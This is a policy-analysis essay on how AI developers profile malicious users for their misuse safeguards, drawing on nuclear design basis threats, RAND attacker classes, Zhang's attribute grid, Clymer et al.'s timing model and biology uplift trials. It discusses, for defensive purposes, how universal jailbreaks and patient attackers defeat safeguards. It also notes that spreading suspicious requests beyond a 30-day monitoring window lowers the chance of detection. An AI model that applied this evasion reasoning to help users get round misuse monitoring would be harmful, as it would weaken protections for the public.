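Meta's "small cells" and Anthropic's "relatively small teams" are more modest exceptions, since they allow for the possibility that a malicious user has accomplices. Amazon's description of a cyber attacker, by contrast, gives "an individual" as its example. G42 twice mentions "a determined actor", which describes persistence or dedication. Magic's $1 million and three months, and Anthropic's "millions of dollars", are the only definite amounts of money or time in these policies' descriptions of malicious users.

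### Thieves get a fuller description

Developers can draw on much better descriptions when they consider people who might steal a model's weights. In a 2024 report on securing weights, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity:

1. amateurs
2. professional opportunists
3. crime syndicates that work online, and insiders
4. institutions with leading cyber abilities, on a routine operation
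5. the most capable of those institutions, on an operation they give top priority.

According to Zhang, RAND considers headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time for each class of attacker. A professional opportunist, for example, is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Someone designing a defence can use this description to rule out attacks that need more people or more time, and can test the defence by hiring one competent person for a few weeks. RAND's description comes close to a small design basis threat, and its classes also combine attributes that plausibly go together, as the IAEA recommends.

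At least two developers have used RAND's work. Google argued in its September 2025 framework that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from help with weapons are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat at the level of RAND OC3 groups". Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the company, and OC3 is the class that includes crime syndicates and insiders. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one of RAND's levels of protection for weights, once a model can help with novel weapons or automate AI research.

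Because Google considered attackers' resources as well as their need for help, it could decide how strongly to protect the weights against them. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it left sophisticated insiders out of one of its security standards in 2025. But Google's argument holds only if people seeking weapons would have to steal the weights themselves. If a crime syndicate steals the weights and sells them, or if somebody posts them online, a poorly resourced actor can get weights it couldn't have stolen itself.

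Oddly, the same companies describe people who might steal a model much more carefully than customers who might misuse it. This may be partly because information security already had a tradition of describing attackers. STIX, a standard format for sharing intelligence on cyber threats, has twelve types of threat actor, seven roles and seven levels of sophistication. Work on biological misuse has less earlier work to draw on, although Zhang credits the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, with separating individuals from groups and grading each by their abilities in AI and biology.

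### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes that developers describe a malicious user by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Together they form a grid, and a profile consists of one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute:

- **Technical sophistication** is skill with AI itself. It runs from people who type prompts into an existing app, through those who run their own models and those who build automated systems around them, to people who can retrain a model's weights or invent new methods.
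- **Prior domain knowledge** is expertise in the harmful field before any help from AI. The middle tier is someone with specific expertise who can plan an approach, and the one above it is someone who can carry out the work and fix problems without help.
- **Organizational capacity** starts with a single person or a cluster of up to four people who share all the work. The later tiers are groups of up to 12, 30 and 100 people with increasingly formal structures, and finally institutions with more than 100.
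- **Operational infrastructure** covers what the actor can already use, such as public resources, a university laboratory, their own purpose-built facilities, or large-scale plants.
- **Financial capacity** has boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million.
- **Time horizon** has boundaries at a day, a week, a month and six months, and includes preparation.

Most of these tiers come from existing theories of skill and of terrorist organisation, but Zhang based the money and time tiers on past attacks. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than the $50,000 threshold. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's money. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Zhang treats the top financial tier as preliminary because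 there are so few cases.

Zhang based the time attribute partly on 272 US terrorism cases with usable dates. A quarter of the plots took 20 days or less to plan, and a quarter took 286 days or more. For cyberattacks, Zhang used the number of days intruders spend inside a network before anyone detects them, which had a median of 14 in 2025. Zhang concedes that the first measure covers preparation while the second covers an attack in progress, and uses both only as rough guides. Neither dataset measures how long people keep trying to get dangerous help from an AI model, which is the figure a developer would want most.

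Two examples show why the attributes might be useful. One is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone, with a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months. The other is a criminal group of five with rented servers and more than $50,000, who know less about their target and want a quick payoff. A framework might call both "moderately capable". Zhang would test how much a model could help the microbiologist by giving trained biologists long planning tasks. For the criminals, Zhang would check how well the model fills gaps in their knowledge over several sessions.

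The examples also show that the tiers are hard to apply. Zhang describes the microbiologist as having minimal experience of AI beyond basic consumer apps, but puts them in the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models. Zhang also puts the criminals, who rent their servers, in an infrastructure tier defined by ownership and control. If Zhang, who designed the grid, places people this loosely, two companies might well place the same attacker differently.

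A more basic difference from a design basis threat is that Zhang's grid leaves developers to decide which attacker to plan for. Zhang regards the six attributes as independent, so any tier of one can go with any tier of another. Five attributes have five tiers and one has four, which gives 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles. Some are hard to imagine, such as a lone amateur with less than $1,000 and a high-containment laboratory. The IAEA has officials remove such combinations and then settle on one description that the operator must defeat. Zhang's grid gives developers a common language, but it is more like the IAEA's blank form than a finished description. It is also mainly a tool for testing models before release, so developers would need another step to decide how strong a filter or an identity check should be.

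The grid covers only an actor's capacities, so it leaves out several attributes of a nuclear design basis threat. The most noticeable is motivation. Zhang's microbiologist is "ideologically committed" and the criminals want money, but these facts appear only in the accompanying text. The grid also leaves out tactics. It has no separate line for inside help, although an "insider position" is one way to reach the second tier of infrastructure. That tier doesn't distinguish between a microbiologist who uses their own laboratory, an outsider with a friend there, and someone with a contact at the AI company.

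The table below compares the IAEA's listed attributes with the wording of developer frameworks and Zhang's grid. Skill is the only attribute the frameworks describe regularly. They often mention numbers and funding but seldom give figures. They contain almost nothing about dedication or planning.

| Nuclear attribute | Developer frameworks | Zhang's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Labels only, such as "terrorists" | No row |
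| Intentions | Kind of harm; OpenAI adds a scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No row |
| Persistence | "Determined actor" (G42); tests of whether banned users can return (OpenAI) | Part of time horizon |
| Dedication | No wording | No row |
| Demonstrated capabilities | Past incidents inform the judgement of remaining risk (Google) | Evidence for the money and time tiers |
| Number of attackers | "Small teams", "small cells", "small organizations"; no figures | Five tiers, from one person to more than 100 |
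| Weapons and explosives | The weapon the user wants help with | No row |
| Tools | Prompting, retraining and agent tools (G42) | Technical sophistication and infrastructure |
| Transport | No counterpart | No row |
| Modes of access | Use of the product or theft of the weights (Anthropic) | Part of infrastructure |
| Influence over operations or staff | No wording | No row |
| Tactics | Jailbreaks, modified models, multiple accounts; usually as things to test | No row |
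| Planning skills | No wording | Part of domain knowledge |
| Practical skills | Level of education or experience | Domain knowledge, five tiers |
| Computer skills | "Low-skilled" to "expert" | Technical sophistication, five tiers |
| Knowledge of the target | No wording | Part of domain knowledge, in the cyber example |
| Funding | "Well-resourced"; figures only from Magic and Anthropic | Five tiers |
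| Insiders | Employees with the highest access, at one threshold (Anthropic); "internal or external" actors (OpenAI) | Part of infrastructure |
| Support structures | State backing, in some frameworks | No row |
| Time available (not on the IAEA's list) | Three months (Magic) | Five tiers |

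## When a missing attribute matters

Some omissions are harmless. For example, the US design basis threat mentions boats and developer frameworks don't, but adding boats to those frameworks would not make any filter work better. An actor profile can serve two purposes, and an attribute that is irrelevant to one may be essential to the other.

### Two jobs for an actor profile

A developer has to decide whether a model needs safeguards and, if so, whether its safeguards are good enough. Shah and colleagues use capability tests for the first decision and red teaming for the second. A description of the attacker can help with both decisions, but each requires a different description.

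Expertise is the natural measure for deciding whether a model gives dangerous uplift. As Zhang points out, what a person already knows determines how much the model has to add. It also affects the kind of help they want. A novice may need the model to supply basic knowledge, while a trained biologist may want help with planning from a collaborator. Zhang borrows three levels of expertise from research on weapons programmes. Novices have a general education, sub-experts know the theory of a relevant field but have never worked on a weapon, and experts have both theory and practice. If a developer knows which of these groups it is worried about, it knows roughly which tasks to test and whom to recruit for an experiment.

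Even for this job, expertise isn't quite enough. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a one-page matrix from an AI security company, sorts cyber attackers by expertise and lists what a model might add for each, with separate columns for gains in expertise and gains in scale. A model might help a technical person who isn't a security expert run a whole attack, or help a cybercrime group send targeted phishing messages in bulk. Expertise still dominates in practice, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, reports that almost all current cyber thresholds are about closing the gap between people with limited training and specialists.

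The other use of an actor profile is to specify what the safeguards must withstand, as a design basis threat does for a nuclear plant. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly recommends that AI developers start by stating what their safeguards have to achieve. For example, a developer could turn a usage policy's ban on malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them. The institute also considers it valuable to name the threat actors and any assumptions. Otherwise the requirement covers every possible user, including a foreign intelligence agency, and no realistic test could show that the safeguards meet it.

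The people who are hardest to stop may not be the people the model would dangerously help. A veteran weapons scientist with government backing may be almost impossible to keep out, but may also have little to gain from the model. The attacker to design against is the hardest to stop among the people the model would dangerously help. A capability threshold identifies those people by their expertise, but how hard they are to stop also depends on their other attributes.

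### A test and a simple model

One way to test whether a missing attribute matters is to compare how the same safeguards perform against two actors who have equal expertise but differ in that attribute. If the safeguards stop only one of them, the attribute matters, and a developer can't judge its safeguards without assuming something about it. Otherwise, the developer can leave it out of the profile.

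Whether a missing attribute matters may depend on the safeguard. An attribute that makes no difference to a trained refusal could make a large difference to an account ban. The attribute also has to change the outcome, so extra money doesn't matter if it only buys an actor a few hundred more failed prompts.

Applying the test requires some idea of how safeguards stop people. The following model is only an illustration. Safeguards hold if

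time needed to get the help > time the actor will spend,

or if

time until the developer finds the actor < time needed to get the help,

as long as, in the second case, the developer also cuts the actor off for good.

A nuclear operator does a similar calculation when it compares how long its barriers will delay intruders with how long its guards will take to arrive. The main difference is the first condition. Vault designers don't count on armed intruders giving up partway, but a person typing prompts at home may well lose interest.

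The base case is one person with a biology degree and no weapons training who wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon. All the numbers are invented. Getting that help past the safeguards would take 10 weeks, and the person is willing to spend 4. The developer's monitoring would find them after 6 weeks. They give up after week 4 with more than half the work still to do, so the safeguards hold.

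If this person had kept going, the developer would still have found them in time, so the safeguards hold for two separate reasons. Of the three numbers, only the time needed can defeat the safeguards by changing alone, if it falls to 4 weeks or less. Changing either of the other two leaves one protection in place. An attribute that affects only patience can therefore look harmless until it is combined with one that affects detection. Testing attributes one at a time is a reasonable start, but a developer that stopped there could miss a dangerous pair.

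The model leaves out a lot, including how much real attempts vary in length. A lucky prompt might work on the first day, so a developer would have to use probabilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this in a fuller model that also starts from the time attackers will spend.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, notes that public harm often depends on a chain of tasks and that an AI model helps with only some of them. A person who gets past every filter may still fail in the laboratory. The timing model covers only the stage at which a developer's safeguards can stop them.

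### Does expertise track the rest?

A developer could accept this test and still defend a profile based on expertise alone, most simply by arguing that the other attributes come with expertise. Skilled people tend to have laboratories, colleagues and salaries, and novices tend not to. If the correlation were strong enough, a developer could infer an attacker's resources from their education and would not need to list them.

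The Aum Shinrikyo cult seems at first to fit this pattern because it combined money, people and expertise. It had thousands of members, its own businesses, a purpose-built chemical plant and scientists. Masami Tsuchiya, its chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had been a graduate student in virology.

Like Endo, Zhang's radicalised microbiologist has graduate training, so a profile based on education would put them at about the same level. But Endo had the backing of a rich organisation, while the microbiologist works alone with less than $1,000.

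The cult's record also gives some support to focusing on expertise. Its sarin killed people in Matsumoto in 1994 and in Tokyo in 1995, but its biological programme failed. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, causing no known deaths, and later genetic analysis matched the bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines. The cult's money and staff evidently didn't make up for its biologists' limited expertise.

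This gives a developer good reason to care about expertise, but it doesn't justify ignoring an actor's other attributes. A capable model may be most helpful to a group with plenty of money, people and time but too little expertise. Such groups would be rare if expertise rose and fell with the other attributes.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are a different kind of counterexample. They killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had prepared and sent them alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one person with very high expertise carried out the attack, and there was no sign that he needed much money.

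The job that gave Ivins much of his experience also gave him access to a specialised laboratory and dangerous bacteria. So expertise may be a fair guide to laboratory access, at least among professionals, but it is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

Zhang's microbiologist is hypothetical, and so is weaker evidence than either historical case. Another of Zhang's examples is a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and patience. Both combinations are plausible, but Zhang's grid can't show how often they occur.

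Two attacks and a hypothetical microbiologist are too few to show how closely these attributes correlate. But even a strong correlation across the whole range of expertise wouldn't make the argument work, because a threshold that mentions undergraduate science degrees has already fixed the level of expertise. Millions of people have such a degree, and the differences among them in money, time and accomplices are what matter for safeguards. The fact that professors usually have better laboratories than undergraduates doesn't show how large those differences are.

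### Must the details stay secret?

Developers may have good reasons not to publish a detailed profile. If a company announced that it expects attackers to give up after 4 weeks, a determined attacker would learn that continuing into week 5 might be worthwhile. A description of the largest group the safeguards could handle would be similarly useful to attackers.

Nuclear practice supports this caution. When operators use a design basis threat to design their security, the IAEA wants governments to protect it as sensitive information. Governments typically protect the underlying threat assessment too. Disclosure is also limited in AI. NIST warns that information about some risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, may be closely guarded. The UK AI Security Institute does not publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive.

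A brief public profile doesn't prove that the developer lacks a more detailed one internally. An internal document could specify the actor's budget, group size and time frame in months. Published frameworks are much better evidence of what developers tell the public than of what they assume when they build a filter.

Still, the nuclear example doesn't justify as much secrecy as this defence requires. The US government hides the number of attackers but publishes many of their other attributes, so outsiders could object to the omission of aircraft. An AI developer could similarly disclose that its profile includes a budget and a group size without giving either figure, which would tell an attacker very little.

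In the nuclear system, the regulator has the same secret details as the operator. If an AI developer keeps its profile from everyone outside the company, nobody else can tell whether the profile is careful, or whether it exists at all. The UK AI Security Institute suggests a compromise, in which developers share the case for their safeguards with relevant third parties for criticism and perhaps publish a redacted version. It also accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive. That is a reason to withhold the design of a filter, but a competitor would gain little from learning what budget a profile assumes for a hypothetical terrorist.

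Magic and Anthropic have already published a few figures of this kind, and apparently neither company thought them too dangerous to print.

### Would the numbers be guesses?

Many figures for the missing attributes would be invented. NIST lists the difficulty of imitating threat actors among the main challenges in managing misuse. An organisation may be unable to simulate accurately a malicious actor's time, resources, infrastructure or niche expertise, and a fully realistic attempt could be dangerous or unethical. Nuclear officials could at least study past terrorist attacks, but there is no comparable record of people trying to get weapons help from AI models over many weeks. A developer might reasonably worry that people would trust an invented figure more than they should.

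A developer that leaves a figure out of the profile still relies on an assumption about it when deciding whether to release a model. If a red team fails to break the safeguards in two weeks and the developer releases the model based on that result, it has assumed that real attackers won't do much better with more time. That assumption is a guess, and it is harder to criticise because nobody wrote it down. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and about the capabilities of different attackers.

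A rough guess can also be useful. In the base case, the person needs 10 weeks, so they give up too early whether they are willing to spend 1 week or 9. An estimate of 2 to 8 weeks is therefore good enough, even if monitoring never finds them. An estimate of 5 to 20 weeks is not good enough by itself, but the developer can infer from it that the safeguards' success may depend on detection, and that it should either strengthen detection or find out more about how long people persist.

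Clymer and colleagues similarly call their own calculations a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They want developers to be cautious about any conclusion that depends heavily on the details. Unlike most frameworks, they also give a figure for their novice's budget, which is less than $30,000. This lets readers argue that $30,000 is too low, which they couldn't do if the novice were only described as "low-resourced".

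The usual response to uncertainty is to assume a stronger attacker, as the IAEA allows. The agency also treats poor data as a reason to consider a design basis threat for a site that might otherwise not need one. It suggests reviewing the threat regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, so an early estimate can be corrected later. An AI developer would probably need to review its estimates more often, since new jailbreaks can appear at any time.

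Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. For example, a developer that assumes every novice has a year and a large budget may block a great many honest biology students to stop an attacker who doesn't exist. This is a reason to choose the figures carefully and record why they were chosen.

### One attack or many users?

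The last defence is that a design basis threat is the wrong kind of description for an AI service. A nuclear plant's security plan has to defeat one attack, even if the attackers come in several teams, whereas many unconnected people may be trying to misuse a popular model in the same week. On this view, a developer should care about the total risk from all of them, and a detailed profile of one attacker would be a distraction.

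The difference is real. Suppose safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts. Against one attempt they almost certainly hold. Against 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

To judge its safeguards, the developer therefore needs to estimate how many people will try. The IAEA's model form has no row for this number, which isn't an attribute of any one attacker, but the IAEA's guide does ask officials to consider the potential frequency of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to define uplift that accumulates over a population of novices, as opposed to uplift that lets a single actor carry out a large attack.

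However, having many users makes their individual attributes more important. Suppose that 1,000 people with biology degrees try to misuse the model in the base case, where success takes 10 weeks. Of these, 990 would give up after 4 weeks, and the other 10 would continue for 20. Only those 10 have any chance of success, which depends on whether the developer finds them and keeps them out. A description of the average novice, who spends 4.16 weeks, would miss them and make the safeguards look sufficient. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by using a distribution of the time people will spend, which can include a small number of very patient attackers.

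The calculation with 1,000 attempts also assumes that the users don't affect each other, but they often do. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no malicious purpose may find jailbreaks and share them. A universal jailbreak, which makes a model answer nearly any question as if it had no safeguards, could let somebody else skip most of the 10 weeks. The time needed then depends partly on what other people have posted online, so safeguards could fail against the person in the base case even if that person's skill, patience and resources stayed the same.

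For these reasons, a developer may need several profiles, along with an estimate of how many people fit each one. This would differ only slightly from using a single design basis threat, since the IAEA already allows governments to write separate ones for different kinds of facility and activity.

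## Time available and persistence

In the IAEA's model form, persistence covers both long attacks and repeated ones. A person who misuses an AI model can show one kind of persistence without the other. An attempt to get a forbidden answer may take an afternoon, while the plan it serves may take months from the first reading to the attack. Some people will try again after an attempt fails, and others will give up at the first ban.

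Suppose that getting dangerous help past the safeguards takes 10 weeks of work, as in the base case, and that a person makes three attempts of 4 weeks each. They succeed halfway through the third attempt if their progress carries over, but if they have to start over after each failure, they never succeed, however many times they try. How much they keep depends partly on the safeguards, since the person keeps any answers they saved but loses a jailbreak once the developer patches it. G42 calls an actor "determined", which doesn't specify how long each attempt lasts, how many the actor makes, or whether progress carries over.

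### A safety case built on time

Clymer and colleagues provide the most detailed public model of how an attacker's time affects safeguards. It appears in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their safety case concerns a hypothetical AI model that would be dangerous without safeguards. The attacker is a novice, meaning one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A "misuse attempt" is a novice's whole effort to cause large-scale harm, provided it lasts more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody can succeed in less time.

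The argument uses three curves:

- A time-cost curve gives the chance of success for each amount of time spent. The developer needs one for a world without the model and another for the model with no safeguards.
- A "willingness to pay" distribution shows how much time different people will spend before they stop.
- A safeguard evasion curve shows how many harmful requests a person can get answered for each amount of time spent evading safeguards.

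Experts on the threat estimate the distribution and the time-cost curve for a world without the model, and use capability tests to estimate the curve for the unprotected model. The evasion curve comes from a red team of contractors and bounty hunters, who try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Constant bans would disrupt this test, so the testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds time to their clocks whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how much time a user loses to a ban.

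An attacker may keep going for longer than the testers did, so the developer has to extrapolate from the test results. Clymer and colleagues consider this difficult enough that they want testing to continue after release, with some testers searching for months.

A developer also has to convert expert hours into a novice's weeks. Suppose skilled testers need 40 hours to defeat a filter and a novice works ten times more slowly (both numbers are invented). The novice needs 400 hours, or 10 weeks of full-time work, which is too long for somebody who gives up after 4 weeks but not for somebody who can spend 39. Clymer and colleagues avoid guessing the ratio by requiring testers who are more skilled than novices on average and counting the testers' time as if it were the novice's. This is cautious, but expert hours stop being a useful measure once a working jailbreak appears online.

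To combine the curves, the developer first adds the time spent on evasion to the curve for the unprotected model:

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q).

Here p_open and p_safe are the chances of success without and with safeguards, r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number of requests a person would make each week without safeguards, and E(r) is the number of weeks they spend evading safeguards to get those answers. The person reaches the same chance of success as they would without safeguards, but E(r) weeks later.

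The yearly risk is then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, and f(t) is the distribution of time people will spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The model's uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model. (The published formula for the risk with no model contains the curve for the unprotected model, which appears to be a misprint.)

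### The curves in small numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone attempting misuse would make ten requests a week to an unprotected model. If safeguards add one working day to each request, a week's work takes three weeks. Someone who persists for 39 weeks then gets as far as they would have in 13 weeks without safeguards, and someone who persists for 12 weeks gets as far as they would have in 4.

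| Weeks a person will spend | People a year | Chance of success, no model | Chance of success, unprotected model | Chance of success, safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 | 3 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 39 | 1 | 1% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The uplift is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08 successes a year. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the expected damage from the uplift would be $80 million a year, which the developer would compare with the risk it considers acceptable.

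The safeguards have cut the risk by more than three quarters, but they have also raised the one patient person's share of the expected successes from about half to two thirds. If two of the ten people were that patient, the uplift would rise from 0.08 to 0.13. The better the safeguards are at stopping impatient people, the more the estimate depends on the number of very patient ones, which is probably the number the developer knows least about.

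The shape of the evasion curve also affects which safeguards work best. Suppose a different set of safeguards delays everyone by 10 weeks at the start, while they look for a universal jailbreak, but not after that. The person with 12 weeks then has 2 left for the work, compared with 4 under the first set, and the person with 39 weeks has 29, compared with 13. A developer that expected attackers to last 12 weeks would choose the second set, and one that expected 39 would choose the first. A 12-week red-teaming exercise would favour the second set, even though the first leaves the 39-week attacker less time to work.

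How long attackers keep trying also affects how quickly a developer must react when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues give their developer one month to fix a problem or restrict access. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level, so one month is fast enough. But the more patient attackers are, the more of them will be partway through a plan when the jailbreak appears. If ten people start each year and each gives up after 4 weeks, an average of about 0.8 are active at any time (10 × 4/52). If each lasts 39 weeks, the average is 7.5 (10 × 39/52), and some may be close to finishing.

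Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can make each one conservative. They assume that attempts are independent and start at an even rate through the year, and that a model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. They also assume that people make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards slow them down. They leave out harms that take only a few requests or a few days and describe them as an open problem, because a developer probably couldn't respond in time.

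The model has another omission that the paper doesn't mention, and it matters more for patient attackers. The paper's hypothetical developer reports the worst offenders to the authorities, but the equations treat detection only as a delay, so no attacker is ever caught and forced to stop. More time can therefore only help the attacker, whereas in practice it may also help the developer find them.

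### How long real plots take

Data on terrorist planning is the closest substitute for data on how long people will misuse an AI model. The 272 cases behind Zhang's time tiers come from the American Terrorism Study, a database built mainly from US federal court records. Zhang gives the total as 1,360 cases, but in the original report, *Sequencing Terrorists’ Precursor Behaviors* by Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2021), the 1,360 are court cases while the 272 are terrorist incidents. The database had 563 incidents, including failed and foiled ones, so nearly half had usable dates, not the fifth that Zhang's total implies.

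Smith and colleagues divided the plots into four groups of roughly equal size by planning time, and compared how often each group failed:

| Planning time | Share of plots | Failed or foiled |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 days | 26% | 24% |
| 21–95 days | 26% | 51% |
| 96–285 days | 24% | 52% |
| 286 days or more | 24% | 53% |

The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the data, is about 20 to 285 days. Zhang gives it as 20 to about 95 days, which covers only the second quarter of the data.

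Zhang also writes that about 5% of cases involved less than a day of planning, one in five took ten days or less, and 98% finished within three years. These percentages match the original's figures for the timing of preparatory acts, such as acquiring materials or watching a target. A fifth of those acts took place in the last ten days before the attack or its planned date. Somebody can buy a component in the final week of a two-year plot, so the percentages don't measure how long plots last.

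With the correct range, plans of 4 weeks and 39 weeks (273 days) both fall within the middle half of plots, but the wrong range makes the 39-week plan look like an outlier. The average plot took 310 days, though a few very long ones, including one of more than six years, raise that figure.

More complex attacks took longer to plan. Of the attacks that Smith and colleagues class as most sophisticated, 72% took more than 95 days. That class combines biological weapons with projectile weapons and aircraft, so the figure is not specific to biological attacks. The database also leaves out plots that never led to a federal case. Zhang warns that AI may shorten timelines, in which case the historical figures would be too high.

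Planning time also doesn't measure patience. A plot may have taken 30 days because the attackers were ready by then, and they might have continued if they had needed longer. The planning times in the data are at best a lower limit on how long attackers would have been willing to plan. This gives safeguard designers another reason not to assume that attackers will give up quickly.

### How long uplift trials last

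Uplift trials compare people with and without access to an AI model. In effect, they estimate the gap between two time-cost curves, but only up to the trial's time limit. Two trials published in February 2026 had very different limits.

The shorter study was led by a different Zhang, with a team from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. ("LLM" stands for large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Participants worked with either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds alternated between the two conditions over two months. The other 47, who could program, typically did one coding task each under a single condition.

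The time limit was 90 minutes per task for four of the eight sets, 4 to 6 hours for three, and 13 hours for one. Participants could stop earlier if they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly checkpoint.

Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of these percentages. On most task sets, the scores of people with models improved as they kept working, while the scores of people without them hardly changed. The measured uplift would therefore have been smaller with a shorter time limit.

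The 13-hour virology task was an exception, with no significant difference between the groups. But the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, which probably removed much of the models' advantage. They had also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had at least 90 minutes available. Experts might have done better with a full 90 minutes.

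Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because it comes from written reflections, and the questions that prompted them asked about unhelpful or frustrating answers without mentioning safeguards. The participants were also working through test questions rather than asking openly for a weapon. When the researchers gave the virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts.

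In the longer trial, which took place in a real laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without AI models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The main measure was whether participants could complete three tasks that together represent the core steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instructor, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

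Only 4 of the 77 people with model access completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to establish much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results were more favourable to the models. People with access to the models got further at 21 of 22 tracked steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A pooled analysis put the effect on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models hindered people, to 2.62. The researchers suggest that future studies may need to run longer to give participants time to finish.

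The sessions came to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, which happens to be how long the person in the base case would keep trying. The trial is therefore fairly informative about what such a person might achieve in a laboratory equipped by someone else, but much less so about a person with 39 weeks. Participants with models had progressed further when time ran out, so more of them might have finished given more time. But those without models might also have caught up, which would shrink the uplift. Eight weeks of data are not enough to tell which would have happened.

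Short tests have another bias. Zhang points out in a master's project that participants may spend the first part of a test getting used to an unfamiliar environment, so a short time limit can make them look less capable than a real attacker who already knows the environment.

Both trials used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's. Neither measured how long safeguards hold. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their trial is evidence about the unprotected curve.

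### From 4 weeks to 39

In the base case, a person would need 10 weeks to get help past the safeguards, but they give up after 4. Monitoring would find them after 6. If they were willing to spend 39 weeks and nothing else changed, the safeguards would hold only because the developer would find them 4 weeks before they could succeed and then keep them out.

The developer has lost its margin for error. The safeguards fail if detection takes 4 weeks longer than expected, or if the work takes 4 weeks less, for example because somebody has posted a jailbreak that saves the person that much time.

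Any figure above 10 weeks would have the same effect as 39. Half of the plots in the American Terrorism Study took more than about 13 weeks to plan. Plotters would spend only part of that time getting help from an AI model, but this developer would still be unwise to rely on people giving up.

OpenAI argues that long projects give monitoring more chances to notice the person behind them. This is plausible, and a simple calculation shows how much it could help. Suppose monitoring has a 15% chance of detecting the person in any given week (another invented number). The chance that it has found them by the end of week *n* is

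1 − 0.85^*n*,

which is 80% after 10 weeks and 96% after 20.

The number of weeks in this formula is how long the work takes, not how long the person is willing to continue. Somebody who is prepared to spend 39 weeks but needs only 10 gives the developer 10 weeks in which to catch them. A filter that doubles the time needed to 20 weeks gives the developer 10 more, so it is useful even against somebody it will never discourage.

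The formula also assumes that every week gives the same chance of detection. In the American Terrorism Study, only the quickest plots had a noticeably different failure rate. Among plots longer than 20 days, the rate barely changes with length, from 51% to 53%. It rises much more with the number of preparatory acts on record, from 32% for plots with two or fewer to 72% for plots with six or more. This suggests that attackers expose themselves through their preparatory acts, not simply by taking a long time.

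The pattern has other possible explanations. Police who infiltrate a plot probably record more of what the plotters do, so foiled plots may only appear to involve more activity. Complex attacks also involve more preparation and may go wrong for technical reasons.

If detection does depend on activity, a patient person could be harder to catch. Suppose they need 100 suspicious requests and each has a 2% chance of leading to their detection. The overall chance is 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%, whether they take 10 weeks or 39. But if the monitoring flags many suspicious requests within a short period, spreading them over 39 weeks would lower the chance. A system that reviews only the last 30 days, which is Anthropic's default retention period for Mythos customers, would cover about a ninth of the 39 weeks at any one time.

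More than half of the preparatory acts in the database took place in the last 90 days before the attack or its planned date. But attackers tended to acquire expertise earlier, often through online research, with about 42% of this activity taking place more than six months ahead. An AI developer may therefore see signs of a plot well before the police would notice anybody buying materials.

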